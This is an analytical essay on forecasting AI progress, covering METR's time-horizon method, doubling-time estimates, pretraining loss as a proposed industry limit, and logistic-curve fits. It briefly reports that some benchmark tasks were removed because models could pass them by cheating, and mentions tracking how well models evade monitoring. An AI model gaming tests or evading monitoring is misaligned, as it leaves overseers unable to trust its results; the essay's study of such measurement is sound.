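If errors are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per step has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task without a mistake. At 99.5% accuracy, it has the same chance on a task of 138 steps, and at 99.9%, on one of 693 steps. On a test of single steps, a move from 99% to 99.5% would look like a small gain on a nearly saturated benchmark, but it doubles the length of the tasks the model can do.

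This shows how a bounded score can hide exponential progress, but it doesn't fully answer Ord. When accuracy is high, n is approximately 0.69 divided by the failure rate, so doubling the task length requires halving the failure rate. If step failures fell only as fast as the loss, by 11% for each tenfold increase in compute, task length would grow by 12%. The fourfold growth in the table would require the failure rate to fall by about three quarters.

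So failures on the steps that matter must be falling much faster than average prediction error. This is plausible because the average includes many tokens that make no difference to a task, and because developers also train models after pretraining in ways the loss doesn't reflect. But it is an extra claim that needs its own evidence.

### Is the failure rate constant?

Ord proposed a version of the same model for METR's data in another 2025 essay, *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* This version measures a task's length by the minutes a human would need, rather than by steps. If an AI agent has the same chance of failing in each of those minutes, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, much as a radioactive substance decays. That amount is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon should then be log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32, times the 50%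 horizon.

Ord found that a simple model with a constant failure rate fitted METR's early results fairly well, but later figures fit it less well. Todd gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 14 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour, whereas the model predicts an 80% horizon of about four and a half hours.

Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. When researchers pool hard tasks with easy ones, the model fails some short tasks and completes some very long ones, which widens the gap between the two horizons. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the failure rate changes as a task goes on.

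Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption more directly. They gave models the simple task of looking up numbers and adding them to a running total, and supplied the plan and all the necessary information. Accuracy per step still fell as the task went on. The models were more likely to make a mistake when their context contained their own earlier mistakes. Making the models larger didn't fix this, but letting them reason before answering helped. When the failure rate rises in this way, long tasks are harder than the simple formula predicts.

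Error correction has the opposite effect. A programmer who introduces a bug can run the tests, notice the failure and fix it, so one mistake needn't ruin the project. Ord noted that human success rates in METR's data fell more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict, perhaps because people correct their mistakes. If AI agents get better at this, their time horizons could grow even if their accuracy per step does not improve.

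The formula is therefore useful for showing that small gains in accuracy can matter a lot, but forecasters shouldn't use it to calculate a time horizon from a benchmark score.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss to compare AI companies' progress. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports this loss as log-perplexity, the logarithm of perplexity. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, a log-perplexity of 0.91 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely options for each token. Pachocki suggested that companies agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models.

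The argument for measuring perplexity is that new abilities appeared as it fell. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. A later model, at about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. One objection is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code through rewards. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's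 version of the ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on Anthropic's capability index. If the 5-point rule applied to that index, the gap would be more than four doublings of the time horizon. GPT-4.5 ranks third of the four models on capability but has the lowest loss, so a limit on loss would have stopped it before o3.

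*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell sharply. A forecaster extrapolating from loss in late 2025 would have predicted stagnation, even though time horizons had grown about 45-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

Part of that flat stretch could be an artifact of a change OpenAI made between GPT-4 and GPT-4o to its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. thezvi mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If they don't, the newer models would look worse than they were, because longer tokens are harder to predict. Comparisons between companies have the same problem. Microsoft could report a directly comparable 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model only because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had access to OpenAI's test data.

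Loss also has a floor, because no model could predict every token with certainty, and nobody knows where that floor is. From GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by 16%. If the floor were 0.6, for example, the part of the loss that a better model could remove would have fallen by 48%. Pachocki acknowledges this, and expects smaller reductions to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. If he is right, a slower fall in loss is compatible with capability growth slowing down, holding steady or speeding up.

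Kaplan's other objections concern incentives. As 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains, a company could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. A limit on pretraining alone could also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models depart from human intentions.

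The two companies disagree less than this suggests. Pachocki had already listed the omission of later training as a weakness. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ" but proposes using it alongside other evaluations. Kaplan wants companies to track how capable finished models are, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

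Kaplan's figures are hard to dispute on whether pretraining loss can stand in for a finished model's capability, but they don't refute Pachocki's larger claim that better pretraining is the main source of new kinds of ability. The evidence for that claim is weak, though, because it comes from a few models at one company and, as thezvi points out, almost everything about AI has been improving at the same time.

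### What makes a good measure

A measure for long-term forecasts should have no upper limit within the range of the forecast. Percentage scores stop at 100, and loss has a similar problem because it has a floor. The ECI and the time horizon have no such limit in principle, but only while somebody keeps writing harder tests. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have yet done well.

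It also helps if the units mean something to the people who will use the forecast. Hours of human work do, at least roughly, since employers pay for labor by the hour. ECI points and log-perplexity need translating first. Todd's favorite measure is revenue, because customers pay more when AI is more useful to them. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. But revenue also depends on prices, competition and the spread of existing products. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* makes the general point that economic value can change with demand even when the thing being valued stays the same.

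Third, the measure must be hard to game, and how developers would want to game it depends on its purpose. A developer competing for customers wants its models to look strong and may train them to do well on popular benchmarks, while one facing a limit wants its models to look weak. The ECI gives some protection against the first kind of gaming because it draws on dozens of tests, including ones that Epoch AI runs itself. Loss is most vulnerable to the second kind, and revenue is hard to fake in either direction.

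No measure does well on all three counts, so the choice depends partly on the milestone. If the milestone is a model that can finish a month-long software project, a forecaster can state the target directly as about 170 working hours. Stating it in ECI points would require a conversion rule that nobody has tested on tasks that long.

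## Estimating the growth rate from test results

METR's time horizon is a good example of how doubling times are estimated, because METR publishes its data and outsiders have reanalyzed it. METR's published doubling times range from just under three months to about seven, and most of that spread comes from choices made in the analysis.

### From test runs to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with a set of 170 tasks. Of these, 66 were single steps that take a person seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97, from HCAST, took a person between a minute and 30 hours. The last 7, from RE-Bench, were machine-learning research problems of eight hours each.

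Kwa and colleagues first timed skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, as they attempted the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person finishes in an hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. For 21 tasks without human times, they used researchers' estimates.

Next, they ran each AI model about eight times on every task and marked each run as a pass or a fail. For tasks that give a score instead, they set the pass mark at human performance.

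They then fitted a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of human time. The curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which p is one half), and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitted values of h and β are the ones that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Similar tasks are grouped into families, and each task in a large family gets less weight, so 16 variants of one problem count as much as four unrelated problems.

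Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

t = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80% success, the bracket is 1/4, so if β is 0.86, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours would succeed 80% of the time on 24-minute tasks and 20% of the time on ten-hour tasks.

A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes its estimated horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of these tasks, failed every attempt at about another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

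### From horizons to a doubling time

Any two models give a rough doubling time:

T = time between releases / log₂(h₂/h₁)

GPT-2, from early 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. That is growth by a factor of 3,300, or 11.7 doublings, in about 74 months, which makes 6.3 months per doubling. Kwa and colleagues instead fitted a straight line through the logarithms of all the frontier models' horizons, plotted against release date, so that the answer didn't rest on two points. They got 207 days, or 6.8 months. (o3 was above the line, which is why the two-point answer is shorter.)

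A bootstrap measured the uncertainty in the doubling time. In each round, a computer drew task families at random from the original set, allowing repeats, then drew tasks within those families and runs within those tasks, and recalculated the doubling time. Over 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the doubling times ranged from 166 to 240 days.

That is a fairly narrow range, considering how uncertain each model's horizon is. All the models attempt the same tasks, so if the tasks are unusually easy for AI, every horizon comes out too long. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor moves the line up on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope, which determines the doubling time. An error affects the doubling time only if it is proportionally larger for some models than for others, and many criticisms of METR's chart concern errors that may affect all models by the same proportion.

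The table gives the main published estimates for the 50% horizon. METR used the original 170 tasks, now called Time Horizon 1.0, through 2025 and replaced them with the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026.

| Estimate | Models released since | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 2019 | 207 days | 166–240 | 3.4× |
| Time Horizon 1.0 | 2019 | 196 days | 162–223 | 3.6× |
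| Time Horizon 1.0 | 2023 | 165 days | 129–211 | 4.6× |
| Time Horizon 1.0 | 2024 | 109 days | not given | 10× |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | 2019 | 197 days | not given | 3.6× |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 | 6.9× |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | 2024 | 89 days | not given | 17× |

The newest figure comes from the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the doubling time is about 3.6 months and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

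Whether the November doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, suggests that growth has sped up depends on which estimate it is compared with. It is much shorter than the 197 days for the whole record, but it is within the interval for models since 2023 and longer than the 89 days for models since 2024.

### The start date

The start date affects the estimated growth rate more than anything else in the table. Over three years, a quantity grows about 48-fold if it doubles every 197 days, 330-fold at 131 days, and 5,300-fold at 89 days. All three doubling times come from Time Horizon 1.1, though METR took that version's three oldest data points from the earlier version.

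Forecasters have good reason to prefer a recent start date, since the methods used to build GPT-2 may be a poor guide to the next model. But a short period contains only a few frontier models, so the estimated doubling time depends heavily on which ones come first and last. Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of 143 days from models released in 2024. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated about 185 days for the same year and about 135 days for 2025 up to August.

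A start date is more convincing if there is a reason for it outside the chart, such as a change in how companies train models. It is less convincing if it was chosen only because the chart seems to bend there. Even if growth were perfectly steady, random error would make some stretches look steeper than others, and anyone looking for a steep stretch would find one. Without an outside reason, it is better to report results for several start dates, as METR does.

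The best figure in the table to start from is probably 131 days. It leaves out the oldest models, has a published interval, and is based on more models than the 89-day figure.

### Which models count

METR fits its trend only to models that were state of the art, which left 17 of the 33 models in Time Horizon 1.0 and 11 of the 14 in Time Horizon 1.1. This restriction makes sense for a forecast of what the best AI can do, because otherwise a cheap model released in 2025 could make progress at the frontier appear to have stopped.

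Counting only record-setting models can bias the estimate, because a model is more likely to set a record if it gets a lucky result. The newest estimates are also the noisiest, so luck probably inflates recent results more than early ones, making the doubling time look a little shorter than it is.

Gaps in testing can have the opposite effect. METR warns against treating its chart as a complete record of the most capable models, and its page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models that have no time horizon. If one of them would have set a record, the chart understates the frontier until METR measures a better model.

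### Whose time counts

The time horizon depends as much on how fast people work as on the AI. Kwa and colleagues had both people and AI agents attempt a few real fixes to METR's software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would.

A horizon measured in maintainers' hours would therefore be much shorter. A factor of 5 is 2.3 doublings, and a factor of 18 is 4.2. At 131 days per doubling, a forecaster using maintainers' hours would expect AI to reach any given horizon 10 to 18 months later. If the factor is the same for short and long tasks, the doubling time doesn't change.

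Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR drew its human times from an exceedingly small and biased sample. The sample is small in places. Only 286 of 558 human attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, and METR based the task lengths only on the successes. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR had human times for just 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more. The other 26 lengths are estimates, and tasks this long matter most for the newest models.

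In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much the uncertainty in human times matters by carrying it through the analysis. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, presumably because people who fail would have needed more time. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

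So Witkin's objection is strong against quoting a particular number of hours, but weaker against the growth rate. It could still matter for the growth rate if the bias depends on task length. For example, if METR happened to give the harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks would be longer than they look, and AI would be progressing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

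If a task that METR lists at t minutes would really take an average professional a time proportional to t^1.1, every difference between the logarithms of two horizons is 10% larger, so a doubling time of 131 days becomes 131/1.1, or 119 days. With an exponent of 0.9, it would become 146 days.

Noise in the measured task lengths gives some reason to expect an exponent below 1. In a research note, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of estimated times are within a factor of 4. With this much noise, the tasks that appear longest are mostly ones whose lengths were measured too high, so the top of the scale is probably stretched.

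### Is human time a measure of difficulty?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praised the care that went into METR's tasks but objected to using human time to measure their difficulty. One task, writing code to process payments, is rated at 23 hours 37 minutes because experts took that long on average, but it isn't necessarily about 24 times as hard for an AI as a one-hour task.

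*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tests whether the difficulty of a task for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. It estimates the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks from the results of 26 models, without assuming that relationship. Human time was a good guide to difficulty overall, but difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

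This makes the recent record harder to interpret. Frontier models crossed most of the flat stretch between GPT-4, with a horizon of about 4 minutes, and o1, with one of about 40. Some of the growth since 2023 may therefore have been easier to achieve than it looks on the chart, which makes it more impressive that growth continued at longer task lengths. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. They point out that the method estimates horizons without using release dates, so it does not force the points onto a straight line.

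### Changing the tasks

METR added 73 tasks for Time Horizon 1.1, removed 15 and revised 53. The removed and revised tasks mostly had confusing instructions or scoring errors, or were easy for a model to pass by cheating. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. (METR describes this as 20% more rapid progress, but a doubling time that is 21% shorter means a growth rate that is 26% higher.)

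The models hadn't changed, although METR re-estimated fewer of them. On the new tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. These changes lowered the left end of the trend line and raised the right end, making it steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend.

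Using a completely different test can change the estimate more. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, which consists of problems from real open-source software projects, and got a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for 2024. They suspected that the time estimates for the easier SWE-bench problems were too low. If so, the bias that depends on task length roughly halved the estimated doubling time.

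Even the software that runs the tests affects the results. When METR changed its tasks, it also switched software, and it tested five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, and o3's fell from 94 to 78. Both changes are well within the margins of error, but they would look like real progress or decline to someone comparing figures from different versions of the chart.

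### When the test is too easy

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually passes and tasks that it usually fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. Lee explains that this made it hard to put an upper bound on the model's ability, so its interval was wide, from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end was more than twice as long as the longest task in the test. David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

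METR had already revised the estimate once, on March 3, 2026, when it corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting software. The software had included a penalty for steep curves. Statisticians often use such penalties, called regularization, to keep a fit from following random noise too closely, but this one made every curve too shallow. For a model near the top of the test's range, most of the data come from shorter tasks that it passes, so a curve that is too shallow falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, which probably explains why Todd's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 14 hours and METR's is now 12.

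Oddly, the corrected estimate can still fall when a model performs better. When METR recalculated it as if Claude Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The fitted curve treats failure on a very easy task as almost impossible, so a few careless failures on short tasks make the whole curve shallower. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and falls to 50% at a shorter task length.

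METR also tried other reasonable ways of analyzing the same results. The table shows some of them.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected estimate | 12 hours |
| Same steepness (β) for all models | about 8 hours |
| Adjusted for noise in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks, adjusted for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

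Every alternative estimate is lower, though all are within the published interval. The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from leaving out a few RE-Bench tasks about optimization, which this model does especially well. Training on the public tasks could also cause such a drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign that the model had memorized the RE-Bench problems. METR considers the selection of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of the statistical choices.

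All this affects a forecast date less than it seems to, because the gap between 12 hours and 5 hours 20 minutes is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at 131 days each. It affects the growth rate more, because a point at the end of a line strongly influences its slope. Growth from GPT-4's 4 minutes in March 2023 to 12 hours in February 2026 gives a doubling time of 4.7 months. The doubling time would be 5.6 months if the true figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 hours, and 3.5 months if it was 66 hours. A fit to all the models would move less than this, but in the same direction.

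METR estimated that the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, the most METR's tasks could reliably measure, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. A forecaster should treat a result like this as a lower limit. Entering it into the fit as exactly 16 hours would understate growth if the true horizon was much longer, and leaving it out would discard good evidence that the frontier had moved.

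Adding harder tasks reduces the uncertainty. With more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or longer, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. The November update extended the range again, but the capabilities it covers "are getting harder to measure", according to its full title.

### The dispute over 50% success

After METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that people were alarmed by a measure that required success only half the time. Marcus considers reliability the main weakness of generative AI and argues that a chart with a 50% threshold doesn't address it.

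How much Claude Opus 4.5 improved on older models depends on the success threshold. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes, a record at the time. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models.

According to METR, the success threshold changes the level of the trend much more than its slope. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days compared with 207 for 50% horizons. Marcus accepts that the 80% chart has the same general shape. If the slopes are equal, requiring 80% success delays the forecast date by a fixed amount. At 131 days per doubling, a fivefold gap adds 10 months, and the elevenfold gap for Claude Opus 4.5 adds 15.

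But that elevenfold gap is a problem for METR's answer, because it is twice the size of the earlier gaps. If the gap keeps widening, 80% horizons are growing more slowly than 50% horizons. Part of the widening is an artifact of the fitting. The regularization mistake and the failures on very easy tasks both make the curve too shallow, which pushes the two horizons apart. METR found that other reasonable fits raised the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%.

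METR also tested how well different curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, and the best curve gave all the models the same steepness. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that it predicts better than METR's standard method. The differences in steepness between models therefore seem to be mostly noise. This supports METR's side of the argument at 80%, because when the steepness is the same, the ratio between the two horizons is the same for every model and the two trends are exactly parallel.

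Marcus has a stronger case about higher success rates, because nobody has data at 95% or 99%. The formula can produce a 99% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, but the result depends almost entirely on the steepness, β. It is about 7 seconds using the steepness implied by the model's own two horizons, and about 83 seconds using the steepness implied by a fivefold gap. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could ruin the result. It expects a similar trend at higher success rates, but it is extrapolating from two thresholds.

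The right threshold depends on the consequences of failure. If a program can check the work and failed attempts do little harm, 50% may be enough, because the user can try again. For work that nobody will check, even 80% is too low.

### A checklist for published doubling times

- Find the start date. Two doubling times are comparable only if they cover the same period.
- Count the models in the fit, then see how much the answer changes without the newest one.
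- Compare the newest model's horizon with the longest tasks in the test. If the two are close, treat the horizon as a lower limit.
- Check how many of the long tasks people completed under timed conditions, and how many have estimated times.
- If the tasks have changed, use only horizons that the testers recalculated on the new set.
- Note the success rate. For an 80% horizon on METR's tasks, divide the 50% figure by about 5, or by 10 to be cautious.
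- Find out what the interval includes. METR's covers the luck of which tasks are in the test, but not errors in the human times or the choice of curve.

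## Judging whether the curve is levelling off

A doubling time estimated from past models is only useful for forecasting if growth continues at about the same rate. Every exponential trend slows down eventually, so a forecaster has to judge whether the slowdown has begun. One way is to fit a logistic curve to the data and look at the curve's ceiling and its turning point, the date when it reaches half the ceiling and monthly gains start to shrink.

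In early 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-curve to METR's data and found that the turning point had already passed. AI models later exceeded the curve's ceiling many times over.

### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

Three equally spaced measurements are enough to determine a logistic curve. Suppose a time horizon is 1 hour in the first year and 2 hours in the second. If it is x hours in the third, the logistic formula gives a ceiling of

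K = 4 / (4 − x)

| Third measurement | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| 3.6 hours | 10 hours |
| 3.8 hours | 20 hours |
| 3.9 hours | 40 hours |
| 3.96 hours | 100 hours |
| 3.99 hours | 400 hours |
| 4 hours | none (exponential growth) |

Raising the third measurement by 5%, from 3.8 hours to 3.99, makes the ceiling twenty times higher. If that measurement is above 4 hours, no logistic curve fits. Real measurements have errors much larger than 5%.

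Data from around the turning point and beyond are far more informative than earlier data. For example, measurements of 10, 20 and 30 hours lie on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 40 hours. If the third measurement is 5% too low or too high, the fitted ceiling is 35 or 47 hours, which is still a usable estimate.

The percentage by which a logistic curve has fallen below the exponential it started on equals the percentage of its ceiling it has reached. At 10% of the ceiling it is 10% below the exponential, and at 50% it is 50% below.

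Errors of 10% or 20% are common in this field. A logistic curve with a ceiling five times the current level would put the newest points 20% lower than an exponential would, and METR's correction to its curve-fitting software moved some of those points by as much. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction changed the estimates for earlier models less, so it bent the trend the way a slowdown would.

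### A turning point in June 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) used 15 record-setting models from METR's data, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. They first fitted a single logistic curve relating a model's 50% time horizon to its release date. The best fit put the turning point at June 6, 2025. METR had also mentioned logistic fits in its original paper, but said they put the turning point far in the future.

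Their second model splits capability into two components:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

The base component is what a model can do without step-by-step reasoning, and it depends on factors such as model size and training data. The reasoning component is the gain from training a model to reason before it answers, as OpenAI first did with o1, and it is zero for models without that training. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each component contributes.

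Each component follows its own logistic curve. In the fitted model, the base component reached its inflection point on November 21, 2024, and the reasoning component was projected to reach its own on June 6, 2026. On this account, growth from larger models and more data was already slowing when reasoning was introduced, and reasoning kept the overall trend going.

Ge and colleagues also tried exponential curves and splines (flexible curves made of joined polynomials) for the two components. They compared all the fits by mean squared error, the average squared difference between the fitted and measured horizons. The last column is the square root of that average, a typical error in minutes if they kept METR's units.

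| Fitted curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Two components, logistic | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Two components, spline | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Two components, exponential | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

The comparison in which the single logistic curve appears clearly best isn't fair, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted that curve by minimizing the same error that the table reports, but fitted the two-component models to the passes and failures on individual tasks. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons.

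The two-component exponential model in the last row is effectively a single exponential when γ₂ is close to zero, so it should be able to fit the data at least as well as METR's curve does. Its error is eight times as large because the fitting procedure optimised something other than this error.

The paper lists other limitations. It calculates all the errors on the data used to fit the curves, so they don't measure how well any curve predicts new AI models. The two-component models also have more parameters than METR's, and nobody has validated the assumption that the components multiply. Ge and colleagues describe their curves as a plausible alternative and accept that continued exponential growth is plausible too.

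The version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, has a much firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. It repeats the claim that the turning point has passed and adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts. The original paper's caveats support that call better than they support the new title.

### Fitting minutes or fitting doublings

Much of the disagreement between the logistic and exponential fits comes from whether they are fitted to raw minutes or to logarithms. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and GPT-5 had one of 137 minutes. If a curve is 10% too high for both, it misses GPT-4 by 0.4 minutes and GPT-5 by 13.7. When these errors are squared, the one for GPT-5 counts about 1,200 times as much, whereas in logarithms the two errors count the same.

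The oldest models have almost no effect on a fit to raw minutes. A curve that gives GPT-2 a horizon of 1 minute instead of 2 seconds is wrong by almost five doublings, but this adds less than one squared minute to the sum of squared errors.

A logistic curve fitted to raw minutes mostly fits the newest few models. Their horizons rose in roughly a straight line, as an exponential also does over a short enough period. A logistic curve is straightest around its inflection point, so the best fit puts that point in the middle of the recent data. I would expect the same result in almost any year.

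A fit to logarithms has the opposite weakness. It gives every doubling since GPT-2 equal weight, so a bend in the last one or two barely moves the line, and a real slowdown could go unnoticed for a while. Logarithms are still the better default because least-squares fitting works best when the errors are about the same size at every point, and METR's errors are closer to a constant percentage than a constant number of minutes.

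### What later models did to the forecasts

The ceiling of a logistic curve is twice its value at the turning point, so the first forecast is easy to check. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's figures of 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, which were released on either side of June 6, 2025. The forecast ceiling was therefore between about 3 hours and 3 hours 40 minutes.

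Claude Opus 4.5 was already above it, at 4 hours 49 minutes according to The Decoder. METR added that result to its chart on December 19, 2025, seven weeks before the preprint's date, but the paper's data stop one model earlier. One noisy measurement wouldn't have settled whether the curve was levelling off, but Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours, twice the estimate for GPT-5.2 according to Lee, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 16 hours or more.

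METR changed its tasks in the meantime, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the single logistic curve's ceiling by the same percentage still leaves it below 6 hours. The interval for Claude Mythos Preview starts at 8.5 hours, so the curve as fitted was wrong.

The two-component model needs a later test because it stays close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026, and only then flattens. If GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes had kept doubling every 196 days, it would have reached about 7 hours by that date. The model's reasoning component was then just past half its maximum and its base component was probably near its maximum, so the model's ceiling can't be much more than twice that horizon, or roughly 15 hours.

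In November 2026, Faisal reported that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks about a work week (40 hours) long and that the exponential trend had not broken. The forecast plateau had not appeared. Even if its ceiling were raised by 55%, it would be only about 23 hours, though the comparison is rough because Kinniment and colleagues had again added new tasks. Another METR report that month found that progress at Anthropic on well-specified tests was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

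The base component doesn't seem to have levelled off for good either. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits the paper's account, but it fell sharply after that.

These results refute two specific ceilings, but they don't show that there is no ceiling, since anyone can refit a logistic curve to the new data and get a higher ceiling. They also leave open the paper's claim that growth will stop if breakthroughs stop. Progress since early 2026 might have come from a third component that the model left out. But if a new component can explain every predicted plateau that fails to appear, no result could refute the theory. To make it testable, its supporters would need to say in advance what counts as a breakthrough and how much growth to expect without one.

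### Stacked logistic curves

The paper's theorem is about what happens when several innovations multiply together and each one levels off. In simplified form, capability at time x is

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Here k is the number of innovations, σ is the logistic function with a ceiling of 1, and α is the distance between successive turning points, which is at least 2. Each factor grows almost exponentially long before its turning point, but long after it the factor is almost exactly 1 and adds no further growth. Multiplying exponentials adds their growth rates, so the overall growth rate at any moment is roughly the number of innovations that have not yet levelled off.

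Ge and colleagues prove that this produces three phases:

- Up to time 0, before the first turning point, capability grows in proportion to e^(kx), to within a factor of 5.
- Between the first turning point and the last, it keeps growing, but at a falling rate.
- After the last turning point, it is between a quarter of the ceiling and the ceiling itself, so it can grow at most fourfold more.

If ten innovations contribute equally to growth, losing the first reduces the growth rate by only a tenth, and the curve still looks almost exponential. Losing the ninth cuts the remaining rate in half. The slowdown is therefore hard to see at first and abrupt near the end.

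In the theorem, every innovation adds to growth from the beginning, even if its turning point is far in the future. This is unrealistic, since reasoning training added nothing before anyone had invented it. The paper's fitted model handles this better, because the factor (1 + γ₂ · reasoning) stays at 1 until reasoning models exist.

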